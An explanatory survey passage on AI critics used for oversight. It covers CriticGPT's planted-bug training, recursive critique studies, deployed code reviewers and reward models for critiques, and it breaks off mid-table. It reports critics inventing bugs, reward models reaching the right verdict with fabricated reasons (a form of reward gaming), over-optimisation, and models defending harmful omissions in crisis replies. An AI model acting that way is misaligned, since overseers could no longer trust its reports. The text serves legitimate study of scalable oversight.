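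A model may also notice an omission without regarding it as a flaw. *DistressBench* (2026) tested replies to people in crisis against a list of what a good reply should include. When shown the relevant criterion, 22 models failed to distinguish a reply that met it from one that did not in only 4.1% of cases. But when given their own account of what was missing, the models wrote a new reply that met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. They often defended the omission. When practical resources were missing, such as where to get help, 39.4% of the models' explanations endorsed leaving them out.

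In deployed critics, developers may want some suspicions to go unstated. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's code reviewer, which is the same underlying model as the one that writes the code. They want it to raise an issue only when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

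If a bug would take ten hours to fix later, checking a comment takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes another two, the critic should report the bug when it assigns it a probability above 25%. If the bug would take only two hours to fix later, the threshold is 75%. A low detection rate can therefore reflect the developer's choice of threshold as well as the critic's ability.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by the model, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. The similar rates suggest that the model can criticise its own work usefully, but they measure whether authors acted on a comment, which is closer to agreement than to detection. When the reviewer had less computation, its detection of bugs that people had already confirmed fell faster on model-written code than on human-written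 code. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean direct measurement of whether a model keeps its advantage in checking its own work.

### Why a critique might be easier to judge

The argument for the other assumption uses ideas from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, even if finding one might take far longer. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check but may be hard to find. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

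In the analogy, the person is a computer with limited time and the model is one with unlimited time. What the person can judge then depends on the task they are given.

| Training method | What the person does | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's answers | Writes the answer | P |
| Human ratings of answers | Checks the answer | NP |
| Human judgements of critiques | Checks one critique of the answer | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
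| Human judgements of critiques of critiques | Checks one objection to a critique | Third level |

The polynomial hierarchy is a ladder of problem classes, each at least as large as the one below. A typical problem on the second level asks whether there is an answer y to question x such that every possible critique c of it fails:

∃y ∀c: the person rejects c as a critique of y

In the lease example, the tenant checks only the clause that the critic cites, and accepts the answer if even the best critique fails. This works only if the critic states a decisive flaw whenever there is one. Complexity theory also assumes a checker that makes no mistakes, but people accept false critiques and reject true ones.

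Some critiques are no easier to check than the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answers to complex economic questions, which may depend on predicting the effects of climate change. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) deals with this by defining a critique as a claim together with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique counts as valid only if a checker with a fixed budget can confirm it. A critic may also object that the answer is too obscure to check within that budget. This definition keeps critiques easy to judge, but it excludes true ones that would take too long to confirm.

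### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the ladder with people. Its 32 participants, all graduates, worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 in each of five subjects. Some participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two such answers, compared them in writing and chose their own answer; the study calls the result a critique. Further participants read two critiques along with the original answers and chose an answer.

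Later participants had more material to work with, so the study compared them with votes that used the same amount of labour. One critique of critiques takes five pieces of work, including the two answers and two critiques it builds on. The same labour could instead produce five separate answers, or one pair of answers and three critiques of that pair. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

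| Subject | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

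Accuracy rose at each step in every subject, and the work rarely took longer. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 minutes for a critique of critiques. In mathematics, participants were right 90.6% of the time, whereas a simple vote among the answers and critiques they had read would have been right 81.3% of the time, so they were not just following the majority.

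The advantage over votes with equal labour is much smaller. Critiques of critiques beat the better of the two votes by four points in mathematics, which is fewer than three questions out of 64, and by less in the other subjects, with no difference in Chinese reading. The researchers added a third level in two subjects. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English, compared with 63.3% for the best vote with equal labour, and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 91.2%. With so few questions, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

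In another experiment, people supervised an AI that outperformed them. Two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, answered harder questions, criticised their own answers, and then criticised those critiques. People judged the output at each stage. The figures in brackets show the accuracy of the AI output they judged.

| Subject and model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
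|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 (46.1) | 56.3 (47.7) | 54.7 (50.8) |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 (63.3) | 70.3 (61.7) | 65.6 (64.1) |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (64.8) |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (65.6) | 71.9 (68.0) |

People who could answer barely a third of the English questions alone got about two thirds right when they judged the larger model's answers. In ten of the twelve comparisons, they were also more accurate than the AI output they were judging, which is encouraging for oversight. Adding levels of critique helped less reliably. Judging critiques was more accurate than judging answers in three of the four cases, but going one level further lowered accuracy in three of the four. Wen and colleagues write that people consistently outperformed the AI's previous output, but their English results contain both exceptions.

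When AI models did all of the judging, critiques generally brought little or no improvement over the original answers. The researchers then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts but less than 70% of the time. On such questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 25.7% for answers and 39.6% for critiques, then 37.9% and 38.7% at the next two levels. On competition mathematics, its score rose steadily but only from 31.7% to 35.9%. Part of the initial gain may come from how the questions were chosen, because a model tends to do better on another try at questions picked for its poor results.

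The critics' results on wrong answers are more worrying. When both answers it was given were wrong, Qwen found the right one 1.1% of the time. Gemma2 9B did so 13.6% of the time, but that fell to 2.7% by the third level. A chain of critiques can evidently settle on an error as easily as on the truth if every level below contains the same mistake.

All of these experiments score the final choice on an exam question. They do not separately measure how often a judge rejects an invalid critique, which a developer needs to know when critics earn rewards for convincing people.

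### Judging one proposed error at a time

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, address that question more directly, though with a model as the judge. Their system, OSVerify, looks for errors in a whole mathematical solution and then in smaller and smaller parts of it. A separate step decides whether each proposed error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. On research-level problems, the model gpt-oss-120b separated serious errors from minor or imaginary ones with an AUROC of 0.90. When the same model judged whole solutions, its AUROC was only 0.68.

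Those two scores cover different sets of cases, and some imaginary errors may be very easy to dismiss. A fairer comparison is how well each method classifies whole solutions as valid or invalid. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 direct judgements, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions.

| Problems | Invalid solutions rejected by vote | Invalid solutions rejected by OSVerify |
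|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Research level | 35.9% | 58.0% |

On average, this left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to read. These gains held at equal computation, unlike those from rewriting summaries. On the research-level problems, OSVerify did better at every budget tested. The labels came from official solutions and human experts, so the figures measure error detection. With stronger models, the system also found mistakes in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after correction.

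Judging a single proposed error is still not always easy. When the researchers required that no valid Putnam solution be rejected, the untrained system could not reject any invalid ones either, because the judge rated a false error in at least one valid solution as highly as any real error. After training on labelled examples of serious and harmless errors, the judge could reject 85.8% of the invalid solutions under the same rule. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) had already used a similar trained judge to stop a critic from earning full reward by giving the right score but inventing faults.

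## CriticGPT: rewarding critiques that people rate highly

OpenAI's 2022 summary critic learned only by imitating critiques that people had written. In June 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues) described CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained to critique computer code in ways that people rate highly. It belonged to the GPT-4 family and started from the same pre-trained model as the ChatGPT of the time. Human ratings can reward a critic for reporting real bugs that the rater would have missed, but also for reporting convincing false ones. The team therefore had people plant bugs in most of the training code, so that raters usually knew of at least one real flaw that a critique should mention.

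### From planted bug to reward

The base task was to answer programming requests, and almost all the data came from OpenAI's training pipeline for ChatGPT. The team kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python. A critique consisted of comments attached to quoted passages of the answer. In one published sample, the request was for a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted that line and wrote that users could bypass the check by giving another folder a similar name. For example, a file in "/safedir2" would pass.

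Contractors who also labelled data for ChatGPT produced the training data, mostly in this way:

1. A contractor edited a model-written program to plant a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug.
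3. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed another severe problem, and whether it contained a nit-pick or a fake problem. A final rating covered its overall quality relative to the others.
4. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

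Obvious bugs would have taught the critic little, so the team gave contractors a critic to test against and told them to check that it missed each planted bug at least once in three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this requirement but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Much of the data came from contractors trying to fool ChatGPT, and much of the rest came from contractors trying to fool an early version of CriticGPT.

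Only the overall rating determines the reward, and the person giving it knows about the planted bug. Mentioning the bug therefore increases the critic's reward only if it raises that person's rating. This is still training for agreement with a human judge, but the judge is certain to be right about one flaw.

### Why a known bug makes ratings more reliable

Without a planted bug, a rater has to check claims that may be obscure and notice what a critique leaves out. Many programs contain no severe bug, and the rater may then choose between two critiques based on style. Planting a bug removes much of this difficulty. For example, someone who had deleted the fee from a correct answer about the lease would know, without rereading the lease, that a critique naming the fee was right and that one omitting it had missed something.

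The contractors' ratings fit this explanation. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nit-picks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary low-rated programs, but agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. Those critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The team suspects that noisier ratings produced a worse reward model. This result is less well supported than their main ones, because GPT-4 replaced the human raters and the team gave no figures. Unaltered programs also contain fewer severe bugs, so the critics may have had less to learn from.

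A drawback of planted bugs is that they differ from the mistakes models make naturally. They were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT's critiques left out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so the contractors' choice of what to plant influenced which errors the critic reported.

To check that no trivial cue gave away the planted bugs, the team also trained classifiers to tell altered programs from good ones. Small models did poorly, though larger ones did better. Critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. In the 2022 work on summaries, the model had seemed to detect more flaws than its critiques mentioned, but here the critic often described a bug that the classifier had missed.

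*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a program instead of contractors to plant bugs. The program changed one thing in a correct solution, such as a comparison or the end of a range, and kept the altered copy only if it failed a hidden test. This produced 7,358 bugs. Half of the reinforcement learning prompts in that paper contained a correct program, whereas most of CriticGPT's training programs contained a bug. The paper's reward comes from running code, so nobody has to rate critiques.

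*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains a model to plant bugs, as McAleese and colleagues had suggested, and to repair them. The model is rewarded for planting valid bugs of suitable difficulty and penalised if its own success rate at repairing them is very low or very high. Failed repairs become new bugs, which should look more like developers' accidental mistakes. But the model practises repairing code rather than criticising it, so the paper doesn't show that such bugs make better critics.

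### Searching through 28 critiques

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious. Its critiques contained fewer false complaints but could also miss more. To get longer critiques without simply accepting more false complaints, the team added a search that runs whenever the critic reviews a program. They called it Force Sampling Beam Search, and it works as follows:

1. Add the mark that opens a quoted passage, which forces the critic to quote part of the program and comment on it. Sample four critiques.
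2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Add the opening mark to the end of each, so that the critic has to find something further to criticise, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two of these eight, and continue in the same way for four rounds in total.
5. Choose the critique with the highest final score from all rounds.

The first round gives 4 candidates and the other three give 8 each, which makes 28. The final score is

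reward-model score + b × number of quoted passages

where b is a bonus that the developer sets. Suppose a critique with two passages has a reward-model score of 1.0, and one with five passages has a score of 0.4. With b = 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With b = 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The developer can therefore make critiques longer or shorter without retraining the critic. The team tried four settings, which gave averages of two to five passages, and used four passages for most results. The bonus is the same for a false complaint as for a real bug, so only the reward model stands in the way of a long list of inventions.

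### What CriticGPT caught

One of the two main test sets contained planted bugs held out from training. The other contained natural bugs, from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had given a low score while pointing out a clear problem. Raters saw a description of the known bug but not who had written each critique. A third experiment used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless".

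| Test set | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT and contractors | Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique 63% of the time |
| Natural bugs | Contractors with and without CriticGPT | Raters preferred the assisted critique 60% of the time |
| Planted bugs | Model critics and contractors | Raters preferred the models' critiques over 80% of the time, and the models caught substantially more bugs |
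| "Flawless" answers | Second review with and without a critique | Reviewers reported a serious problem in 24% of cases with a critique and 6% without |

The 63% is unlikely to be due to chance. The team's interval, 60.5% to 65.1%, covers about one standard error in each direction, so a conventional 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%. But raters may prefer a critique for its style. The bug counts on planted errors are better evidence of detection, because raters recorded whether each critique mentioned a specific bug known to be there. A person had already caught every natural bug, so those bugs can't be used to test whether CriticGPT finds what people consistently miss.

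The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They expected that some people could beat the models. They also estimated, by a rough extrapolation, that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match the trained critic's performance on planted bugs without search.

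The 24% and 6% figures are hard to compare because they come from different procedures. For the 24%, CriticGPT first criticised a large number of "flawless" answers, and people reviewed only those in which it reported a problem. For the 6%, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any critique. The gap may therefore have three causes: CriticGPT picked out the worse answers, its critiques helped reviewers see real flaws, and some critiques convinced reviewers of flaws that weren't there. Because nobody had planted errors in these answers, we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. Still, it is impressive that a critic trained on Python was useful at all on these tasks, most of which had nothing to do with code.

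One experiment used programming-contest tests, rather than human judgment, to determine which solutions were correct. The team paired solutions to hard contest problems so that one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques gave them no significant help. The critic was an early version without the search, and it wrote only one critique of each solution, whereas the team had sampled many solutions to find pairs that would challenge people. The result may reflect that imbalance more than the usefulness of critics in general, but it is the closest the work came to measuring whether people judge more accurately with a critic's help.

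### Finding more and inventing more

Precision is the share of a critic's complaints that are real flaws, and recall, or detection rate, is the share of real flaws that it reports. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nit-pick or a hallucinated bug (one that doesn't exist). Models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

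In the "/safedir" critique, CriticGPT identified a real security hole but also complained that the program opened files only for reading, although the request hadn't mentioned writing. The team says that CriticGPT hallucinated at least one of its warnings about a different program, which encrypted text. The hallucinated warning sounds at least as confident as the one about "/safedir". CriticGPT produced fewer nit-picks and hallucinations than ChatGPT, but far more than the contractors did.

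People and the critic worked well together because they made different mistakes. In the team experiment, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false or trivial complaints. They were also more precise than CriticGPT alone at any search setting with similar coverage. So the contractors contributed mostly by filtering, which helps remove invented bugs but doesn't help with bugs that neither they nor the critic mention.

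The team also did not know which balance of precision and recall was best. A critic is meant to improve the human labels that train the base model, so to find the best balance, a developer would have to collect labels with each balance, train a separate model on each set of labels and compare the code those models write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive.

For the same reason, they never tested whether using CriticGPT leads to better code. They assumed that labellers who catch more bugs will produce better training data. This seems plausible, but they noted that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make the base model worse. For instance, if a critic always flags missing error messages, labellers may mark down programs without them, and the base model may learn to add error messages everywhere while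 its serious bugs remain. Unlike careless mistakes, this bias would not average out, because the same critic would bias every labeller in the same way.

### Code reviewers in daily use

Critics now review a great deal of real code. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and the critic comments on it before anyone merges it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote.

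Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped OpenAI's later reviewer but was unsuitable for deployment. CriticGPT saw one short piece of code, while the newer reviewer can search the whole code base and run programs. Giving GPT-5 these abilities led it to catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Training specifically for review improved the results further. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers rated comments on recent open-source changes and found that the trained reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant ones.

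Trębacz and colleagues put precision first for the deployed reviewer and accepted somewhat lower recall, since programmers will stop using a noisy tool. They favored recall for the automatic checks that train a code-writing model, to catch as many mistakes as possible. They warn that a single critic used for both jobs could fail at both, and they describe their own balance between precision and recall as an "opinionated guess".

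By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Its accuracy is much harder to establish. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Several times, Trębacz had dismissed a comment as wrong, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right.

Companies therefore rely heavily on what developers do with the comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) finds that industrial studies differ mainly in which reaction they count as evidence that a comment was useful. OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings incorrect. But Anthropic told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that "marked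 incorrect" means an engineer actively closed the comment without fixing anything, so a false alarm that everyone ignored would not count.

Developers often ignore review comments. For *HalluJudge* (2026), researchers collected 2,000 comments by a reviewer that the software company Atlassian uses internally, and only 557 had drawn a reaction from developers. The reaction was positive for 370, about two thirds of the comments with reactions but fewer than a fifth of all the comments. Even a code change is ambiguous evidence. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem, and an adoption rate may record only one of the first two. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, a measure that depends less on opinions about comments.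 They give no numbers, and other improvements could have contributed.

Tests with known flaws are more direct. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes an OpenAI test built from known violations of a project's own rules and safe changes that should not be flagged as violations. The reviewer found 98% of the violations when given the written rules and 58.3% without them. Srikanth doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the safe changes but says that broad rules easily created noise. False alarms had been a serious weakness of earlier systems. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), some combinations of tool and model produced more than seven invalid suggestions per pull request. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judged correct code to be faulty, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

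GitHub, the largest host of shared code, now sells different positions on the trade-off as separate products. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, gives these figures:

| Tier | Independent reviewers | How the system filters their findings | Issues caught (estimate) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another AI reviewer checks them | 61% | $1.18 |
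| Max | 8, across three models | Another AI reviewer checks and combines them | 67% | $7.90 |

Balanced had the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. Max found about two-thirds of the issues, more than Balanced, but cost almost seven times as much. GitHub tested the two on different sets of changes.

Voting takes little work, but it discards comments about some of the bugs most worth finding. Suppose a comment needs votes from two of four reviewers, who work independently. If each has a 60% chance of noticing an obvious bug, the comment appears 82% of the time. If each has only a 10% chance of noticing a subtle bug, at least one finds it 34% of the time, but two or more do so only 5% of the time. A hallucination that each reviewer has a 10% chance of producing also gets through 5% of the time, so voting can't distinguish it from the subtle bug. A checker that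 looks at evidence might be able to, and in one of GitHub's examples, such a checker dropped a warning about a crash after finding that another file already handled the problem.

Some reviewers now also learn from developers' reactions after deployment. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* describes Bugbot, a reviewer made by the programming-software company Cursor. When Bugbot left its test phase in July 2025, developers had resolved 52% of the bugs it reported by the time they merged the change, and Cursor treated the rest as false positives. The rate has since risen to about 78% on public projects, where a language model judged whether developers had addressed each comment. Cursor used the same method on OpenAI's reviewer and found a rate of 45%, while OpenAI reports 52.7% from its own use. The rate therefore seems to depend on whose code is reviewed and who measures it.

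Bugbot turns three kinds of feedback into review rules: reactions to its comments, developers' replies, and human reviewers' comments on issues it missed. It can switch off a rule that keeps drawing negative reactions. This has a similar effect to rewarding highly rated critiques, although it doesn't retrain the underlying model. If a team habitually dismisses real warnings about customer data in its logs, the rules could lead Bugbot to stop raising them, and its resolution rate would go up. Human reviewers' comments could restore the warnings, but only if a reviewer notices the problem.

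## Critics that reach the human verdict for the wrong reasons

CriticGPT's raters had to read every critique they rated. There is much more data in which a person only marked which of two answers is better, and developers use it to train generative reward models. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a generative one writes a critique comparing the two answers and then picks the better one. In the usual form of training, the reward is 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of what the critique contains.

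In the lease example, suppose answer A gives only the two months' notice, answer B adds the fee in clause 14, and a person has marked B as better. Here is what four different critiques would earn:

| Critique | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "A leaves out the fee in clause 14." | B | 1 |
| "B is more detailed and easier to follow." | B | 1 |
| "A is wrong because clause 9 requires three months' notice." (The lease has no such rule.) | B | 1 |
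| "Both answers are clear." (The critic then picks at random.) | A or B | 1 half the time |

Training on these rewards therefore reinforces the invented rule as much as the real reason. Guesses are also rewarded about half the time, because there are only two options. If a critic finds the real reason in half of all cases and guesses in the rest, its verdict is right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts are guesses.

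### How often the reasons are wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often critics reach the human verdict with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between answers and wrote down their reasons, and had a language model compare each critic's main arguments with the human ones. Among verdicts that matched the human label, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's came with a flawed critique, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a generative reward model. On mathematics problems, whose answers are much harder to guess, right answers rarely came with invalid working.

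*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical case. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Human experts preferred the answer that named the game and kept to the limit. OpenAI's o3 chose the same answer and gave three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose that answer but gave none of the experts' reasons. It praised the answer's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

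Training on verdicts alone can make this problem worse. In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Chinese company StepFun trained the model Qwen3-14B this way. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Both its verdict and its reasons were right in 40.1% of cases, down from 44.5%.

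The experiments in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* suggest how this happens. During verdict-only training, the share of a critic's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Careful checking had little effect on the reward, so the critic came to rely on cues that took less work and predicted the label about as well. A second critic, also rewarded for its reasons, had almost the same verdict accuracy throughout training, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in their reasons.

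A critic's reasons matter when it is used to train another model. Lai and colleagues trained the same chatbot with each of two critics that had nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.1% and 74.7%. The first critic gave wrong reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts, and the second for 59%. The chatbot's reward rose steadily with both critics, but its scores on outside tests improved with the first and collapsed with the second, a sign of over-optimisation.

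Across all the critics tested, how often a critic was right for the right reasons correlated at 0.95 with the trained chatbot's performance, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. The comparison covered only a handful of critics, several of them versions of the same model, so the exact correlations deserve little weight.

### Rewarding a match with the human critique

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba wanted to reward good critiques as well as correct verdicts, so they first looked for an automatic way to recognise a good critique. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as a test. When they asked GPT-5 mini whether each critique was correct, it agreed with their labels in 24 cases, about the rate expected by chance. When it compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique of the same answers, it agreed in 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45. The sample is tiny, but the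 results suggest that these models struggled to judge a critique without a human one to compare it with.

The comparison counts only arguments strong enough to decide the choice by themselves. Precision is the share of the critic's arguments that match a human argument, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the critic found. The two combine into a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

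The critic's reward is then:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. In the lease example, suppose the human critique gives one decisive reason, the missing fee. The critic picks B each time.

| Main arguments in the critique | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bonus |
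|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fee | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The fee and one invented fault | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| The fee and two invented faults | 1/3 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| One invented fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The bonus rewards a critique that gives the real reason, not one that gives only an invented fault, although an invented fault can still get through beside a real one. Precision is essential because when the team rewarded recall alone, the critic learned to write far too many criticisms, like the hypothetical critic that faulted every lease answer. Even with F1, long training led the critic to repeat the same criticism. The team then told the comparing model to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

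A critic's reward must still depend on its verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a critic rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them. The paper multiplies the reward for the verdict by the reward for the reasons, so a critic needs both a correct verdict and matching reasons to earn any reward.

### MetaRM: predicting the match

Few datasets include human critiques. Wang and colleagues trained on 164,062 pairs of answers, of which 36,255 had a human critique and the rest had only a verdict. Giving the bonus on the pairs with human critiques and the plain 0-or-1 reward on the others worked worse than never giving the bonus. The team attributes this to the conflict between the two reward schemes.

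They therefore trained a grader of critiques, called MetaRM, to predict the reward where no human critique exists. It is a copy of the critic whose last layer outputs a number instead of text. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The critic writes several critiques, with verdicts, for each pair of answers.
2. Where a human critique exists, GPT-5 mini compares the arguments, and the formula above gives the reward.
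3. MetaRM learns to predict those rewards from the question, the two answers and the critic's critique. It never sees the human critique.
4. MetaRM then scores the critiques of the verdict-only pairs.
5. The critic trains on the rewards from both groups.

On a verdict-only pair, a critique with the right verdict earns

1 + max(0, MetaRM's prediction − 1)

A prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, and a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1. MetaRM can therefore add a bonus but cannot override the human verdict.

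MetaRM has to be updated throughout training because the critic's writing changes. A version frozen at the start became steadily less accurate. In a smaller experiment that kept human critiques for only half the pairs, critics based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 61.7% accuracy without MetaRM, 62.7% with the frozen version and 63.6% with the updated one. Training with the updated version worked about as well as training with human critiques for every pair.

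In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 63.4% over seven test sets, compared with 61.6% for the same training without the bonus. The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but 63.4% is the average of the seven scores it lists, so the gain is 1.9 percentage points instead of 3.2. The correction also weakens the evidence from some of the paper's ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributed. Giving the bonus even for wrong verdicts lowered the average only to 62.8%. Training MetaRM on the verdict-only pairs as well gave 63.3%, practically no change.

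An experiment on programming problems gives stronger evidence. A model wrote several solutions to each problem, the critic chose one, and software tests checked whether it worked. A single solution from the model passed 77.1% of the time.

| Solutions to choose from | Verdict-only critic | Critic trained with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

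Choosing from more solutions led to slightly worse code with the verdict-only critic but better code with the other critic. The score did not depend on human opinion.

The team also trained two chatbots, one with each critic. Four AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the new critic in 52.3% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39.4%, with ties in the rest. The preferred chatbot gave shorter replies, so a bias toward longer replies doesn't explain the result.

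### EnGRICH: reusing the criteria

A human critique contains more information than MetaRM's single number can carry. If the number is low, the critic has no way to learn which argument it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to keep that detail. Their grader of critiques, MetaCritic, has two parts. One reads the question and the two answers and lists one to five specific points that a good critique should make. The other checks the critic's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e for the three counts, the score is

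Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For the lease, the three points on the list might be that A omits the fee, B gives the fee correctly, and A gives the notice period correctly. A critique that makes the first two points and doesn't mention the notice period scores 4/5 = 0.8. One that makes the same two points but wrongly criticizes A's notice period scores 4/6, or about 0.67, so making a false claim lowers the score more than leaving a point out.

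But the formula counts only points on the list, so the score would stay at 0.8 even if the critique invented a rule about deposits. Wang and colleagues use an F1 score, which would at least include the invented rule as an error when calculating precision.

A critique with the right verdict scores 1 plus half its Keypoint-F1. If all eight of the critic's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, they all score zero and the critic has nothing to learn from. MetaCritic then shows the critic the list and the marks for one failed attempt, without revealing the right verdict, and the critic tries again. If the new verdict is right, the critic trains on the new attempt as though it had written it without the hints.

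The criteria originally came from people. Li and colleagues used 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of them with human critiques. A larger language model turned those critiques into reference lists of criteria, and MetaCritic learned to write similar lists without seeing the critiques. It then kept learning alongside the critic. For pairs with a human critique, MetaCritic's reward was higher when its list ranked the critic's attempts in the same order as the reference list did, with right verdicts always above wrong ones. For the other 48,000 pairs, its list only had to rank attempts with right verdicts above those with wrong ones.

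The team trained critics from two starting models and tested them on seven benchmarks covering general chat, mathematics, code, safety and creative writing. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
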